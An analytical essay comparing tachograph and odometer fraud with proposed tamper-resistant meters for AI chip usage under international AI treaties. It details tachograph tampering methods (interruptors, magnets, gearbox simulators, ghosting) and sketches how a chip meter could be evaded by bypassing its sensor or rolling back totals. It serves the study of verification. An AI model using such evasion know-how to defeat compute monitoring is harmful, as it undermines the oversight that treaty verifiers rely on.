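# Digital tachographs and odometer fraud as precedents for tamper-proof AI chip usage recording

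## What a usage record has to prove, for trucks, cars and AI chips

A usage meter records how much a machine has been used, so that someone other than its holder can read the count. James Watt fitted one to his steam engines in the eighteenth century. European law now requires one, the tachograph, in most heavy trucks and coaches, and every car has an odometer. Researchers planning for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would like a comparable meter for AI chips. In each case, the machine's holder may gain from a false reading, and several decades of fraud in trucks and cars provide evidence of how people produce one.

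### Watt's locked counter

Boulton and Watt, the partnership that brought Watt's engine to the Cornish mines in the 1770s, made its money from use more than from sale. The partners asked for a third of the value of the coal that a mine saved by pumping with their engine instead of the older Newcomen type, as Samuel Smiles recounts in his nineteenth-century biography *Boulton and Watt*. Somebody therefore had to know how much pumping the engine had done, and the engine stood at the mine, in the hands of the people who would pay. Watt's answer was a counter on the engine's main beam. The Science Museum Group's *Watt's engine counter and framed diagram* describes a surviving example: a locked box in which a pendulum drives a train of counting wheels, with dials that advance in powers of ten. Watt's inspectors read the sealed counters from time to time and billed the customer, according to Anderson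 (2020), in *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering. (Anderson speaks of revolutions; on a Cornish pumping engine the counter registered strokes of the beam.)

*Engine Dues* uses a document about the engine at the Hallamanin mine to reconstruct how a stroke count became a bill. At six strokes a minute, the engine would make 8,640 strokes in a day, or 259,200 in thirty days. By Watt's method, which used three Newcomen engines at the Poldice mine as its standard, an equivalent Newcomen engine running nonstop would burn about 2,504 bushels of coal in those thirty days. If the counter showed half as many strokes, the calculation allowed half the coal, 1,252 bushels. The partners then subtracted the coal their own engine had burned and claimed a third of the value of the difference, so each stroke the counter missed would have lowered the bill.

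The surviving complaints are more about what the counter measured than about its lock. Mine owners objected that it counted a short stroke the same as a full one. William Pole's *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (1844) records a second complaint, that the saving looked larger because it was measured against engines without the engineer John Smeaton's improvements. Those improvements had raised the work done per bushel by 40 or 50 per cent. No lock could settle either complaint, because both were about what the count represented. The owners found the arithmetic too complex and never fully accepted it. Fixed annual sums, like the £700 that Boulton had agreed for the Chacewater engine in 1778, eventually replaced it.

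Engines also changed hands. According to the National Archives catalogue, some passed through as many as five mines, with new terms for each set of owners, and the engineer Richard Trevithick agreed to pay the premium on a "pirate" engine. The partners had no readings from an engine without a counter, so they needed to know where the engines were as well as what the dials showed.

### The chain, and where people break it

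Any such meter depends on a chain. A sensor responds to an activity, a link carries the sensor's signal to a recorder, and the recorder turns the signal into a count and stores the total. A reader then takes down the figure, and someone acts on it, for example by sending a bill or starting a prosecution. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, valued counting machines as a check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the knavery, of human agents" in a chapter called *Registering Operations* (reissued 2010). A chain that copes well with inattention and idleness may still do badly against deliberate cheating, because a cheat looks for the weakest part.

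In under-recording, a cheater stops the meter, slows it or feeds it false input so that some use is never counted. The tampering happens at the sensor, the recorder or the link between them, before the use is added to the total. For example, a householder might wire a bypass switch across an electricity meter. In rollback, the meter counts correctly and someone later lowers the stored total.

Detecting a rolled-back total and detecting under-recorded use require different evidence. A rolled-back total was once higher, so anyone who wrote down the higher figure can expose the change. Under-recorded use was never added to the total, so comparing old readings with new ones won't reveal it. Detecting it requires a separate, independent measurement of the same activity. Electricity companies have one in the feeder meter, which might measure the supply to thirty houses at once. They compare its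 readings with their sales of prepaid electricity to those houses. Anderson, who helped design the prepayment system used in South Africa, calls the discrepancy a noisy signal, because customers hoard prepaid tokens and meter readers lie about when they took a reading. The discrepancy provides little more than leads for investigators and a statistical check on the books.

Whether a false reading is too high or too low depends on the holder's motive. A taxi driver wants the meter to show more miles than the cab has driven, while a truck driver wants it to show fewer. Motive also affects whether breaking the meter is worthwhile. A truck still drives with a broken tachograph, but a firm that breaks its postage meter cannot send its letters.

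Tamper-resistant equipment makes interference hard, as the lock on Watt's box did. Tamper-evident equipment makes interference leave a trace that an inspector can find, as a seal does. Resistance fails when the attacker brings better tools than the designer planned for. Tamper evidence is no use if nobody inspects the equipment, if the cheat has a supply of fresh seals, or if the inspector finds a broken seal and no penalty follows. Writers on AI chips often use a third term, "tamper-proof". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, uses it for a server that would enforce compliance by itself. Taken literally, the term means that nobody can interfere, whatever their tools. It is safer to ask how much resistance a design offers, to whom, and what trace an attack would leave.

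### Three meters

The tachograph helps enforce rules meant to keep exhausted drivers off the road. According to Anderson, drivers falling asleep account for 20 per cent of accidents in Britain and drunkenness for 3 per cent. A truck's mass also makes a crash more likely to kill. Most countries therefore limit truck drivers' hours. Anderson puts the typical limit at 8.5 hours a day. The EU regulation generally allows nine hours of driving a day and requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours, plus minimum daily and weekly rest. New European trucks have carried digital tachographs since 2006. A sealed motion sensor on the gearbox sends data on the truck's movement and speed to the vehicle unit, the recorder in the cab. The vehicle unit stores the record and copies it to the driver card, a personal smartcard that ties the hours to one driver.

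Both the driver and the haulage firm can gain by hiding driving hours, and they often collude. The tachograph also controls the truck's speed limiter, and investigators use its records in illegal waste dumping cases, so drivers have further reasons to attack it. Anderson considers it a design error to give people so many motives to attack one device. The tachograph's most useful feature for the comparison with chips is that half of its job is to prove an absence, namely that the truck did not move during a rest period.

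An odometer records the total distance a car has travelled. Buyers use the figure to judge wear, so a seller who lowers it can ask a higher price. In Britain this is called clocking, and Anderson notes that it became a kind of computer fraud once odometers went digital. A truck driver who is over the limit knows it at the time and wants to stop the tachograph from recording it. Most car owners have no reason to tamper with the odometer until they decide to sell, when the miles have already been counted, so the natural way to cheat is to roll it back.

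The AI chip usage meter is still a proposal. An AI chip is a processor built for the very large amounts of arithmetic needed to train an AI model and to run it afterwards (inference). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Developers of the most advanced models need thousands of chips. One reason states might limit the use of these chips, and the one behind this draft agreement, is the belief that AI far beyond human ability could lead to human extinction if it is built before anyone knows how to control it. The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The paper concedes that the political will for this does not exist yet. *Verification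 of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives a reason that does not depend on a view about extinction. It argues that rivalry over advanced AI could turn into an arms race, and that trusted ways for rivals to check each other's claims would lower the tension.

Chips are easier to meter than research or data because an inspector can count them and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes a Prover, the state that tries to show it is keeping an agreement, from a Verifier, the state that examines the evidence. It argues that without a way to verify compliance, governments may have to forgo deals that both sides would want. Proposed meters range from logs kept by the chip to a second computer attached to it. Both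 appear in *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to the development of superhuman AI.

Set side by side, the chains look like this. The last column describes one plausible version of a chip meter.

| Part of the chain | Watt's counter | Tachograph | Odometer | AI chip usage meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Engine strokes | Driving and rest | Distance covered | Computation |
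| Sensor | Pendulum | Motion sensor | Wheel or gearbox sensor | Power sensor, or counter on the chip |
| Link | Escapement | Cable to the cab | The car's wiring | Connection to a monitoring device |
| Recorder | Counting wheels | Vehicle unit | Dashboard electronics | Monitoring device |
| Stored total | Dials | Vehicle unit and driver card | Mileage figure | Energy used or operations performed |
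| Reader | The partners' inspector | Roadside or company inspector | Buyer or garage | Foreign or treaty inspector |
| Person who acts | Boulton and Watt | Prosecutor | Buyer | Governments in the agreement |

### A chip read at two sites

Suppose an inspector reads the meter on a chip at one data centre. Workers then ship the chip to another data centre, where a second inspector reads the meter again. The agreement forbids running the chip between the two readings, so they should match.

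Proposed AI agreements would require moving many chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V*, a draft treaty article, aims to bring the vast majority of AI chips into monitored facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes locating the chips at one point in time and then monitoring them with security cameras or on-chip mechanisms. A building's cameras could not monitor a chip after it left. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests spot checks on chips' location and ownership from manufacture to destruction. These checks would show that a chip had arrived, but not how it was used in transit.

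An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At 40 per cent of that rate, a thousand of them would pass the 10²² threshold in about seven hours and the 10²⁴ threshold in about a month. If the consignment took a week to arrive, a meter that failed to record for seven hours, one twenty-fourth of the journey, could miss a run that needed approval. The chips could not do this in their crates, since they need power, cooling and fast connections to one another, so a cheat would have to divert them to a third building.

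Matching readings at two inspections are consistent with three histories. The chip may have stayed idle, it may have run while the meter was stopped or disconnected (under-recording), or it may have run with the meter counting before someone restored the old figure (rollback). A used-car seller wants to lower the figure a long way, and an earlier reading exposes the drop. But someone cheating on a chip only has to restore the number the first inspector wrote down, so they can use the earlier reading as a target.

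The second reading therefore proves idleness only if the meter stayed attached to the same chip, worked for the whole journey, and could not have had its count lowered. A meter that loses power in transit has the same blank record as one attached to an idle chip, so it would need its own power supply or some other way to show that nothing happened while it was off. The UN Scientific Advisory Board addresses this difficulty when it describes power meters that would provide evidence of their own uninterrupted integrity as well as of their measurements. Harack and colleagues list the uneven burden of proof for negative claims among the general problems of verification, and proving that a chip was idle is a clear example.

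Proposals for checking AI agreements tend to cite precedents from arms control. MIRI cites inspections under the START nuclear treaty, and Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Applying findings about vehicle meters to chip meters requires inference. Some of those findings may depend on features of trucks and cars, so each step of the inference needs its own argument.

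Findings about the recording chain itself probably apply to AI chips too. If people defeat well-protected recorders by attacking the sensor that feeds them, any meter whose sensor sits outside the protected part may be open to the same attack. Other findings may depend more on conditions on the road. Trucks pass toll booths and police cameras, which were not built to check tachographs but provide a second source of evidence. A chip in a closed hall passes no such checkpoints, although it does draw power. It also matters how many people might cheat and who they are. Anderson observes of tickets and household meters that most people will not cheat until someone industrialises the fraud and makes it seem easy and safe, so the authorities can do a lot of good by going after the suppliers. This may work less well against a government with a hall full of chips, which could develop its own means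 of cheating.

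## Paper tachograph charts and the 1998 forecast for their digital successor

Before 2006, most new European trucks recorded each day's activity on a disc of waxed paper. The disc turned once in 24 hours beneath three styli, which marked the truck's speed, the distance it covered and the driver's mode of work, according to TRL, a British transport research company. The driver wrote his name, the starting place, the vehicle number, the date and the odometer reading in the centre. He carried the current week's charts and one from the week before, and his employer kept the older ones for a year.

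The traces held far more detail than was needed to add up a driver's hours. *What chart analysis can reveal* (Commercial Motor, 1971) describes how the German tachograph maker Kienzle read charts after accidents, using a magnifier and a turntable that moved the chart by 0.003 mm for each second of the journey. *Swift, Hawk-Eyed Tacho Readers* (Semple, 1985) profiles Peter Needham, a Birmingham analyst who had trained with Kienzle for three years. He magnified charts 25 times, read speeds to within 1 km/h and checked his results against an Ordnance Survey map. Commercial Motor reports that he and a colleague could tell a falsified chart from a faulty tachograph, which sometimes saved the job of a driver whose employer had wrongly accused him.

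This worked because the traces had to agree. Speed over time gives distance, so a mark on the speed trace with no matching distance had to be false. Kienzle's analysts used that rule to disregard marks caused by the jolt of a crash, and inspectors could use it to find tampering. A chart reproduced in *Monitoring and Metering* shows the speed jumping from zero to over 100 km/h several times around 11 a.m. A truck can't accelerate that fast, so someone had interrupted the power. Where the distance trace also breaks, someone had opened the unit.

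However, the speed and distance traces both came from the same gearbox signal, so a cheat who cut it off at its source lowered both together, and they still agreed. To catch him, an inspector needed evidence from outside the truck, such as the road distance between the places handwritten in the middle of the chart. Dundee is about 800 km from Southampton by road, so a chart that shows the trip as 600 km is false, however good the seals look. To frustrate this check, some drivers gave their starting point as La Hoya, a name that 17 villages in Spain share.

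### What 1,060 convictions show

In the late 1990s the European Union (EU) planned to replace the paper chart with a smartcard, and the British transport department paid Ross Anderson of Cambridge University to work out what might go wrong. His study, *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998), begins by describing how people were already cheating, drawing on a survey by the Vehicle Inspectorate, the British enforcement agency, of 854 convictions of drivers and 206 of operators (the firms that ran the vehicles).

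| Method | Drivers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural tricks, without tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Interference with the supply (sensor, cable, power, seals) | 25% | 21% |
| Interference with the instrument itself | 5% | 7% |
| Radio-controlled devices and similar | 5 convictions | 1 conviction |

Most of these people had not modified the tachograph. Some wound the clock forward to simulate a rest, or passed off a hitch-hiker as a relief driver. The most instructive procedural trick is "ghosting", in which a firm's charts make it look as if it has more drivers than it does.

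Suppose a firm wants to send one truck a day in each direction between Dundee and Southampton. The journey takes about ten hours, which is too long for one driver to do every day, so the firm should employ four drivers. With ghosting, it employs two. They set out from opposite ends, meet at Penrith in the north of England, swap trucks, put in fresh charts and drive home. Each driver has then made two charts that day but keeps only one to show.

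| Day | What the Southampton driver drove | The chart he shows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | To Penrith and back | Penrith to Southampton |
| Tuesday | To Penrith and back | Southampton to Penrith |
| Wednesday | To Penrith and back | Penrith to Southampton |

The driver has slept at home all week and driven about twice the hours on his charts. But to an officer who stops him on Wednesday evening and reads the charts, he appears to have driven up on Tuesday, slept in Penrith and started for home, and to spend every other night there.

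In ghosting, the tachograph counted every kilometre correctly, but the firm assigned half of them to a driver who did not exist. This differs from under-recording and rollback, and better seals would not have prevented it. A chip meter might have the same gap if someone could present one chip's correct reading as another's. Ghosting needs the firm's help, and the firm's other paperwork could expose it. Anderson remarks that a surprising number of truck companies worked out of cheap wooden sheds at a safe distance from the trucks, and that the office would conveniently burn down when officials demanded pay records and ferry tickets.

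The radio-controlled interruptor was at the other extreme. It was a red plastic cylinder, labelled as a Japanese voltage regulator, that was spliced into the tachograph cable and that the driver controlled with a key fob. One press lowered the recorded speed by 10 per cent, a second by 20 per cent and a third to zero, and a fourth returned the tachograph to normal. The device could be placed almost anywhere in the truck's wiring, and miniature versions fitted inside the tachograph. Police who caught a speeding truck on radar but could not find the device had difficulty getting a conviction, because the record from a sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted the radar reading.

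Only six of the 1,060 convictions involved such devices, yet police intelligence suggested that their use was becoming widespread. Both can be true, because a false chart is far easier for an officer to notice and for a court to accept as proof than a hidden device. The survey's percentages imply about 727 convictions for procedural tricks, or some 120 for every one involving a radio device. Nobody knows how much more likely a procedural cheat was to be convicted than an interruptor user, but if it was 120 times, the two kinds of cheating were equally common.

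A later change in British law shows how much such counts depend on enforcement. In March 2018, officers gained the power to issue roadside fines for past offences found in a driver's records, and fines rose almost tenfold, according to *Monitoring and Metering*. The increase probably does not reflect a similar rise in cheating.

The other estimates from 1998 are rougher but suggest a much larger problem than the convictions do. Informed people in Britain thought that 5 to 10 per cent of drivers offended persistently and about half occasionally. The persistent offenders clustered at certain firms, and when inspectors examined those firms' vehicles closely, they found signs of past tampering on 20 to 40 per cent. Elsewhere in Europe, industry sources named two member states where hardly anyone bought charts, so there could be very few convictions there for falsifying them.

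### Why electrical pulses were easier to stop than a turning cable

Tachographs had already gone through one big change of technology before they became digital. Manufacturers kept the paper chart but replaced the rotating wire cable that drove older tachographs with a gearbox sensor that sent electrical pulses. Jamming the cable was likely to shear it or strip the gear teeth, but a driver could stop the pulses without breaking anything and start them again before the next checkpoint.

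Tampering with the tachograph took very little skill. Unscrewing the sensor by 2 mm made the truck appear stationary. A wire and lead seal was supposed to prevent this, so drivers bribed fitters to wind the wire the wrong way, which made it loosen instead of snapping when the sensor was unscrewed. Other drivers earthed the cable or swapped the tachograph's fuse for a blown one. One truck model ran its anti-lock brakes from the same circuit, so a blown fuse disabled them too, but many drivers still made the swap.

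Anderson writes that the move to electronic equipment led to a tenfold rise in convictions for tampering with the supply. Commercial Motor's *Time to Pay* (1998), an alarmed editorial, repeated the figure. Anderson does not report how many trucks had each kind of tachograph, and if electronic ones were much more common, they would account for more convictions anyway. The tenfold figure may come from his survey percentages, which work out at roughly 233 supply convictions for electronic tachographs and 23 for mechanical ones. If so, it compares two types of instrument at one time and does not measure a rise.

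The same percentages do support the narrower claim that cheats turned to the cable once it became the easy part to tamper with, whatever the size of each fleet. Among technical offences with mechanical tachographs, about a third involved the supply and the rest involved the instrument itself. With electronic tachographs, about 95 per cent involved the supply. The survey cannot show whether the total number of cheats rose.

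### Scoring the forecasts

Under the EU's draft regulation, the whole digital system "must be tamperproof". Anderson thought that no available card could meet that standard, and warned of a large-scale breakdown in control. His reasons were specific enough to check, and when he reviewed them in *Monitoring and Metering*, he found that he had mostly been right. His assessment of his own forecast deserves some suspicion, but the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) provides a check from the regulator's side.

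Anderson's most alarming forecast was that forged workshop cards would go on sale in the ferry terminals and transport cafés where drivers bought interruptors. It did not come true. In the prototypes, cards proved they were genuine using secrets common to the whole system, so anyone who extracted those secrets from one card could make every type of card and forge every type of record. Extraction took laboratory equipment worth about 150,000 ECU (the euro's predecessor), which many universities had. Pirates had already forged satellite television cards this way, and BSkyB was replacing all its cards about once a year.

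The designers then adopted public-key cryptography, which limits the damage from breaking a single card. By Anderson's account, his critique helped to persuade them. In 2011 the Commission still described weaknesses in the encryption as something that might allow manipulation in future. Drivers who wanted a second card had found it simpler to borrow a real one. Since nobody fielded the design that Anderson attacked, it seems fairer to treat his forecast as a successful warning than as a bad prediction.

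The 1998 forecast was plainly right that the digital system would lose redundant data. A paper chart held the equivalent of several tens of kilobytes for one day, while the prototype driver card had little more than five kilobytes for all of a driver's records. The planned vehicle unit would keep detailed speeds for only 24 hours. Worse, drivers no longer had to record the town where they began and ended work, only the country. The Commission judged the country record "practically useless for enforcement purposes", and inspectors told it that losing the towns had hurt their work. They could no longer use the towns to catch a false distance, such as 600 km recorded for a trip from Dundee to Southampton.

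Some countries have checked tachograph data against independent records that do not depend on the tachograph being secure. Germany encouraged systems that reconcile the data with fuel, delivery and payroll records. British enforcers compare a sample of logged journeys with sightings by number-plate cameras, and investigate a company more closely when the two disagree.

**Abrupt failure.** An experienced inspector could sense that a paper chart was wrong and look further. Anderson argued that a digital system would either indicate a violation or not, so a successful attack would leave no grounds for suspicion. This looks about half right, because digital records can also contain oddities. The Commission notes that manipulation can leave impossible accelerations and decelerations in the data. Eurowag, which sells inspection software, advertises automatic detection of more than 20 types of manipulation,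 but gives no figure for what the software misses. A truck that goes from 80 km/h to a standstill in one second is as suspicious in a digital file as on a paper chart, provided that the file keeps the speeds. By analogy, a chip meter that stored only a running total would give an inspector much less to work with than one that stored a dated trace of power use.

**Mixed fleets.** Anderson predicted that ghosting would become easier while digital and paper tachographs were both in use. A firm could run one truck of each kind, so that each driver would have five hours on his card and five on a chart, with no surplus charts to mix up at a checkpoint. The changeover took fourteen years, and he reports that his prediction proved well-founded, but gives no count of cases.

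He also suggests that some operators bought digital tachographs early because they were easier to tamper with. His evidence is that about 20 per cent of the fleet had them by 2008, somewhat more than he would have expected. But ordinary sales of new vehicles could account for the European figures. Four years after digital tachographs became compulsory, the Commission counted just over 1.5 million vehicles with them, and about 400,000 new vehicles a year would add up to 1.6 million. Operators also had an honest reason to switch, since the Commission estimated that digital recording saved firms €286 million a year in administration.

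A driver who wanted to hide his record could destroy his card with mains electricity and then drive legally for 15 days without one. By 2020 Anderson listed this as an actual problem and added that a truck's own 24-volt supply would also work. Static electricity ruins perhaps 1 per cent of cards a year, so it is hard to prosecute a driver over an occasional dead card. The sources don't give the number of drivers who destroy their cards deliberately.

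He was also right to complain that the proposals did nothing about the seal on the gearbox sensor, as drivers later removed the sensor and fed it false motion. He called the planned launch in 2000 totally unrealistic, and the system did not become compulsory until 2006. He also told his readers to expect bogus tachographs with hidden extra features, but his 2020 review does not mention any.

Anderson's overall forecast was too pessimistic. He feared that much fraud would become almost impossible to detect, that the rules would fall into disrepute and that many hundreds more people might die on the roads before the authorities regained control. The later evidence shows nothing like this. *How compliant is Britain's fleet?*, from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which now does the British checks, reports a downward trend in serious offences, although tachograph and drivers' hours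 offences remained the two most common in the agency's traffic checks. Anderson's own verdict in 2020 was much milder. He said that going digital "wasn't an improvement".

### Did going digital reduce fraud?

The Commission disagreed with even the milder verdict. In its 2011 assessment, it called the digital tachograph "a great improvement" in enforcement and in reducing the risk of fraud, and said that enforcers widely agreed. It also described the recording as tamper-proof, although a few pages later it discussed magnets, devices that alter the sensor's signal, and fake seals sold online.

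Neither side has enough data to show whether digital tachographs reduced fraud. The Commission concedes that quantitative evidence of a reduction is limited and that it had no historical data on fraud. Member states had reported only once since the launch, for 2007 and 2008, so no comparison was possible. The Commission's estimate of current offending is also doubtful. It assumes that 2 per cent of vehicles break the tachograph rules and arrives at 45,000, but 2 per cent of the six million vehicles with tachographs would be 120,000.

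Anderson likewise says that nobody has collected comparative fraud statistics. He relies on officials' view that unrealistic journeys are about as easy to spot as before, but that the devices behind them have become harder to find. The bibliography of his *Security Engineering* gives the source as a DVSA reply to a freedom of information request in January 2020. The dispute therefore rests on the impressions of two groups of officials, and they disagree on the facts, since the Commission thought that attempts at manipulation had generally become easier to detect.

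Tachograph and record offences made up 372 of the 569 convictions for heavy goods vehicle offences in Britain in the year to March 2023, according to Commercial Motor's *Hot Topic* (2023). A rise in that number would not show that cheating had increased, because better policing could also raise it. Ordinary roadside checks are also a poor measure of how common cheating is, because inspectors stop the trucks that look suspicious.

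Randomly chosen trucks would be a better basis, and Britain has been checking them since 1997. The Department for Transport sets the sample and DVSA examiners do the checks, according to the department's *Commercial vehicle fleet compliance checks, 2020 to 2022*. The *Fleet compliance checks summary report 2011 2012*, by DVSA's predecessor, VOSA, covers a period when paper and digital tachographs were both common. If the original check sheets recorded which kind each truck had, someone could still compare offence rates for the two kinds. The comparison would have to allow for the trucks' age and type of work, because those with digital tachographs were newer and may have gone to different firms.

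Random selection still doesn't help an examiner find an interruptor inside a cable harness. To detect one, researchers would have to strip down the same trucks in a workshop or compare their logged journeys with camera and toll records, which would reveal missing kilometres whatever the method of cheating. They would need nearly 4,000 trucks of each type to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a fraud rate of 2 per cent from one of 3 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Most paper-chart trucks have now left the road, so any answer is probably in old inspection files and camera logs.

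## The encrypted motion sensor and the devices that feed it false motion

The radio-controlled interruptor worked because the cable from a truck's gearbox carried plain electrical pulses, and nothing in the signal revealed that some were missing. The EU tried to stop this with the first-generation digital tachograph, which was compulsory in vehicles registered from May 2006. Its motion sensor contains a small processor that encrypts the pulses before they enter the cable. Cheats responded by changing the movement that the sensor measured, so that the vehicle unit received a false signal with valid encryption.

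### Pairing the sensor with the vehicle unit

The sensor and the vehicle unit need a shared secret key to encrypt the pulses, and someone has to deliver it to them. A telephone line that issued keys to garages would have been easy to abuse. *Monitoring and Metering* points out that fitters had long conspired with drivers, and that garage staff had used such helplines to get codes for stolen cars and car radios.

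In the method Anderson describes, the garage never handles the key. The sensor already holds a key and sends it to the vehicle unit when the power comes on. A new vehicle unit accepts the first sensor that sends it a key, and from then on works only with that sensor. Engineers call this trust on first use, or the "resurrecting duckling" model, after the way a duckling follows the first moving, noisy thing it sees after hatching.

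When a sensor fails, a workshop uses its workshop card to erase the key in the vehicle unit, which can then pair with a replacement. This also gives a dishonest fitter a chance to install a doctored sensor, so the vehicle unit should permanently log every re-pairing. An inspector who found four re-pairings in a year could ask the owner for four repair bills. But one model of vehicle unit logged re-pairings and power cuts under the same error code, so an inspector could not tell from the log which had happened.

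The EU's *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3821/85* (1985), written for paper-chart tachographs and later extended to digital ones, sets the rules for the sensor in a security appendix. The sensor must be able to confirm the vehicle unit's identity when the two connect, when power returns after a cut, and periodically in between. It must reject copied and replayed authentication data, and it must send its readings in a form that lets the vehicle unit check where they came from and whether anyone altered them on the way. An interruptor in the cable can still block or change the signal, but the vehicle unit can now detect that.

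The appendix also requires a sensor with a case that opens to be able to detect an opening for at least six months without external power, although it may wait until power returns to record it. A chip meter in a shipping crate would need something similar, and the requirement suggests that regulators thought it feasible for a small part bolted to a gearbox. However, the requirement covers only interference with the case, so meeting it would not show whether the machine had run in the meantime.

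After at most 20 consecutive failed authentication attempts, the sensor must log the failure, issue a warning and go on sending unprotected data. The tachograph therefore keeps recording speed and distance during a fault, but nobody can authenticate that part of the record.

The drafters foresaw the attack that would cause the most trouble. Their list of threats includes users who try to "manipulate the motion sensor input", for example by unscrewing the sensor from the gearbox. Cryptography does not help against this, so the appendix relies heavily on people, calling for seals or similar devices on the joint with the gearbox, approved workshops, periodic inspections and random police checks. The seals turned out to be a weak point. The European Commission reported in its 2011 assessment that no European standard set a minimum strength for them, and that some were fragile or easy to forge.

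### Forty-five minutes of false rest

The simplest tool is a magnet, which disrupts how the sensor detects movement. By 2011 the trick was so well known that popular television programmes in several member states had explained it.

Anderson describes a more elaborate device, the gearbox simulator, which is a black box containing electromagnets and electronics. The driver unscrews the genuine sensor from the gearbox and puts it in the box, where the electromagnets imitate a turning gear. A second sensor, supplied with the box, replaces the genuine one in the gearbox. On command, the box passes on all, part or none of the true movement.

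Suppose a driver has driven for four and a half hours and must take a 45-minute break. He sets the simulator to hide all movement, selects "rest" on the tachograph and keeps driving at 80 km/h. By the end of his recorded break he has driven another 60 km. The table shows how the false signal travels from the gearbox to the inspector in a truck with only one source of motion data.

| Stage | Check at this stage | Does it expose the false rest? |
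|---|---|---|
| The gearbox turns, and the simulator blocks the movement | Seal on the genuine sensor | Yes, if an inspector looks and the cheat has not fitted a new seal |
| The genuine sensor detects no movement | Detection of an opened case | No, because nobody has opened the sensor |
| The sensor encrypts its reading and sends it | Pairing, authenticity and integrity | No, because the right sensor sent the message and nobody altered it |
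| The vehicle unit stores a rest period | Agreement of speed with distance | No, because both are zero |
| The vehicle unit copies the rest to the driver card | Agreement of the card with the vehicle unit | No, because both records come from the same signal |
| An inspector reads the stored speeds | Search for impossible braking | Yes, if the speed drops from 80 km/h to zero at once |
| An inspector looks beyond the truck | Camera sightings and toll records | Yes, if any of them fall within the 45 minutes |

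All the electronic checks up to the driver card rely on the sensor's reading, which was already false. They can show that nobody altered the reading afterwards, but not that it matches what the truck did. Anderson says of the simulator that "secure sensing is harder than it looks". The appendix aims for the vehicle unit to determine speed and distance "fully and accurately", but its technical requirements start with the accurate processing of whatever input the sensor receives.

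This suggests that a chip meter could have the same gap. Even if its sensor signed every power reading, someone could power the chip through a second cable that bypassed the sensor. Every signature would be valid, but the recorded total would be too low.

A magnet probably leaves less evidence than a simulator, since the driver can apply it from outside without unscrewing anything. In either case, officers have little chance of seeing the device at the roadside, because the sensor is hard to reach. According to the Commission, they have to rely on broken seals, unrealistic changes of speed and any events logged by the vehicle unit. Workshops can find the hardware more easily.

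### The police estimate of 30 per cent

Two European bodies, TISPOL for the traffic police and Euro Contrôle Route for transport inspectors, told the Commission that magnets and similar devices accounted for about 30 per cent of tachograph offences. The Commission repeated the figure in its 2011 assessment but acknowledged that there were no quantified data on how often these frauds occurred.

It is unclear whether the 30 per cent is a share of the offences that officers detected or of all the offences they believed drivers were committing. Member states reported about 300,000 recording-equipment offences from nine million roadside checks in 2007 and 2008. If 30 per cent of those involved sensor manipulation, there would have been about 90,000 cases in two years, or one for every hundred checks.

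The 30 per cent figure seems high if it covers only attacks on the encrypted sensors of digital tachographs. Even in 2010, only about a quarter of the vehicles with tachographs had digital ones. For these attacks to make up 30 per cent of all tachograph offences, drivers of those vehicles would have had to commit them more often than their share of the fleet would suggest. They may have done so, but the police may also have been counting magnets on the electronic sensors of paper tachographs, or thinking only of offences with digital equipment.

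Detection rates also varied widely between countries. Across the EU, about 3 per cent of roadside checks found an offence involving the recording equipment. The same two bodies put the British rate of fraud or manipulation at 10 to 20 per cent. British inspectors may have chosen trucks better or searched them more thoroughly, and either would change the mix of offences found as well as the number. The 30 per cent figure is best read as evidence that experienced officers considered sensor manipulation a major form of fraud by 2011. It is too weak to show a trend or support a comparison with the convictions in the 1998 British survey.

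### A second source of motion data

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, had studied attacks on the digital tachograph and the risks of a new adaptor for light vehicles. The preamble to *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) includes two of its recommendations. It recommended that designers protect the step between the moving part and the sensor against tampering, "such as by the use of magnets". It also recommended that they corroborate the movement data with additional, independent sources inside and outside the system.

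The regulation turned this into requirements that applied from 1 October 2012. A new motion sensor had to either be immune to magnetic fields or react to them, in which case the vehicle unit would store a sensor fault. The vehicle unit also had to check the sensor's data against at least one independent source of motion information. If the sensor showed a standstill while the other source showed movement for more than one uninterrupted minute, the vehicle unit had to record a "Vehicle Motion Conflict".

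This would have caught the driver on his false break. About a minute after he blocked the signal, the vehicle unit would have registered a conflict and logged its start and end times and whose card was in the slot. The regulation does not prescribe what the independent source should be, although Anderson describes the change as an extra motion sensor. Wheel-speed data from the anti-lock brakes would be an obvious candidate. Satellite position became a standard part of the system only with the smart tachograph.

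The second source has to be independent in practice. Both sources are in a truck that a would-be cheat controls for weeks at a time. He now has to falsify two signals consistently, which is harder, but he has the time and privacy to try.

The wording also leaves some room for under-recording, because the compulsory event covers only a false standstill. If the simulator passes on two-thirds of the movement, a truck travelling at 90 km/h appears to be doing 60. A vehicle unit that receives speed values from the second source "may" then record a conflict if the two sources disagree significantly for over a minute, but the regulation does not require it to. Hiding a third of the speed would not turn driving time into rest, so it would do little for a tired driver, but it would help one who wants to hide speeding or distance. A meter of AI computation would also have to detect partial under-recording,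 because a total that is a third too low could hide a forbidden training run.

For each of the last ten days on which a conflict occurred, the vehicle unit keeps only the longest one and a count of similar events that day. It also keeps the five longest from the past year. If a driver took two false breaks every working day for a month, most of them would have no individual entry by the end of the month. The regulation also bars the vehicle unit from storing these conflicts on the driver card. The card shows an ordinary rest, so an officer has to read the vehicle unit to find the conflict.

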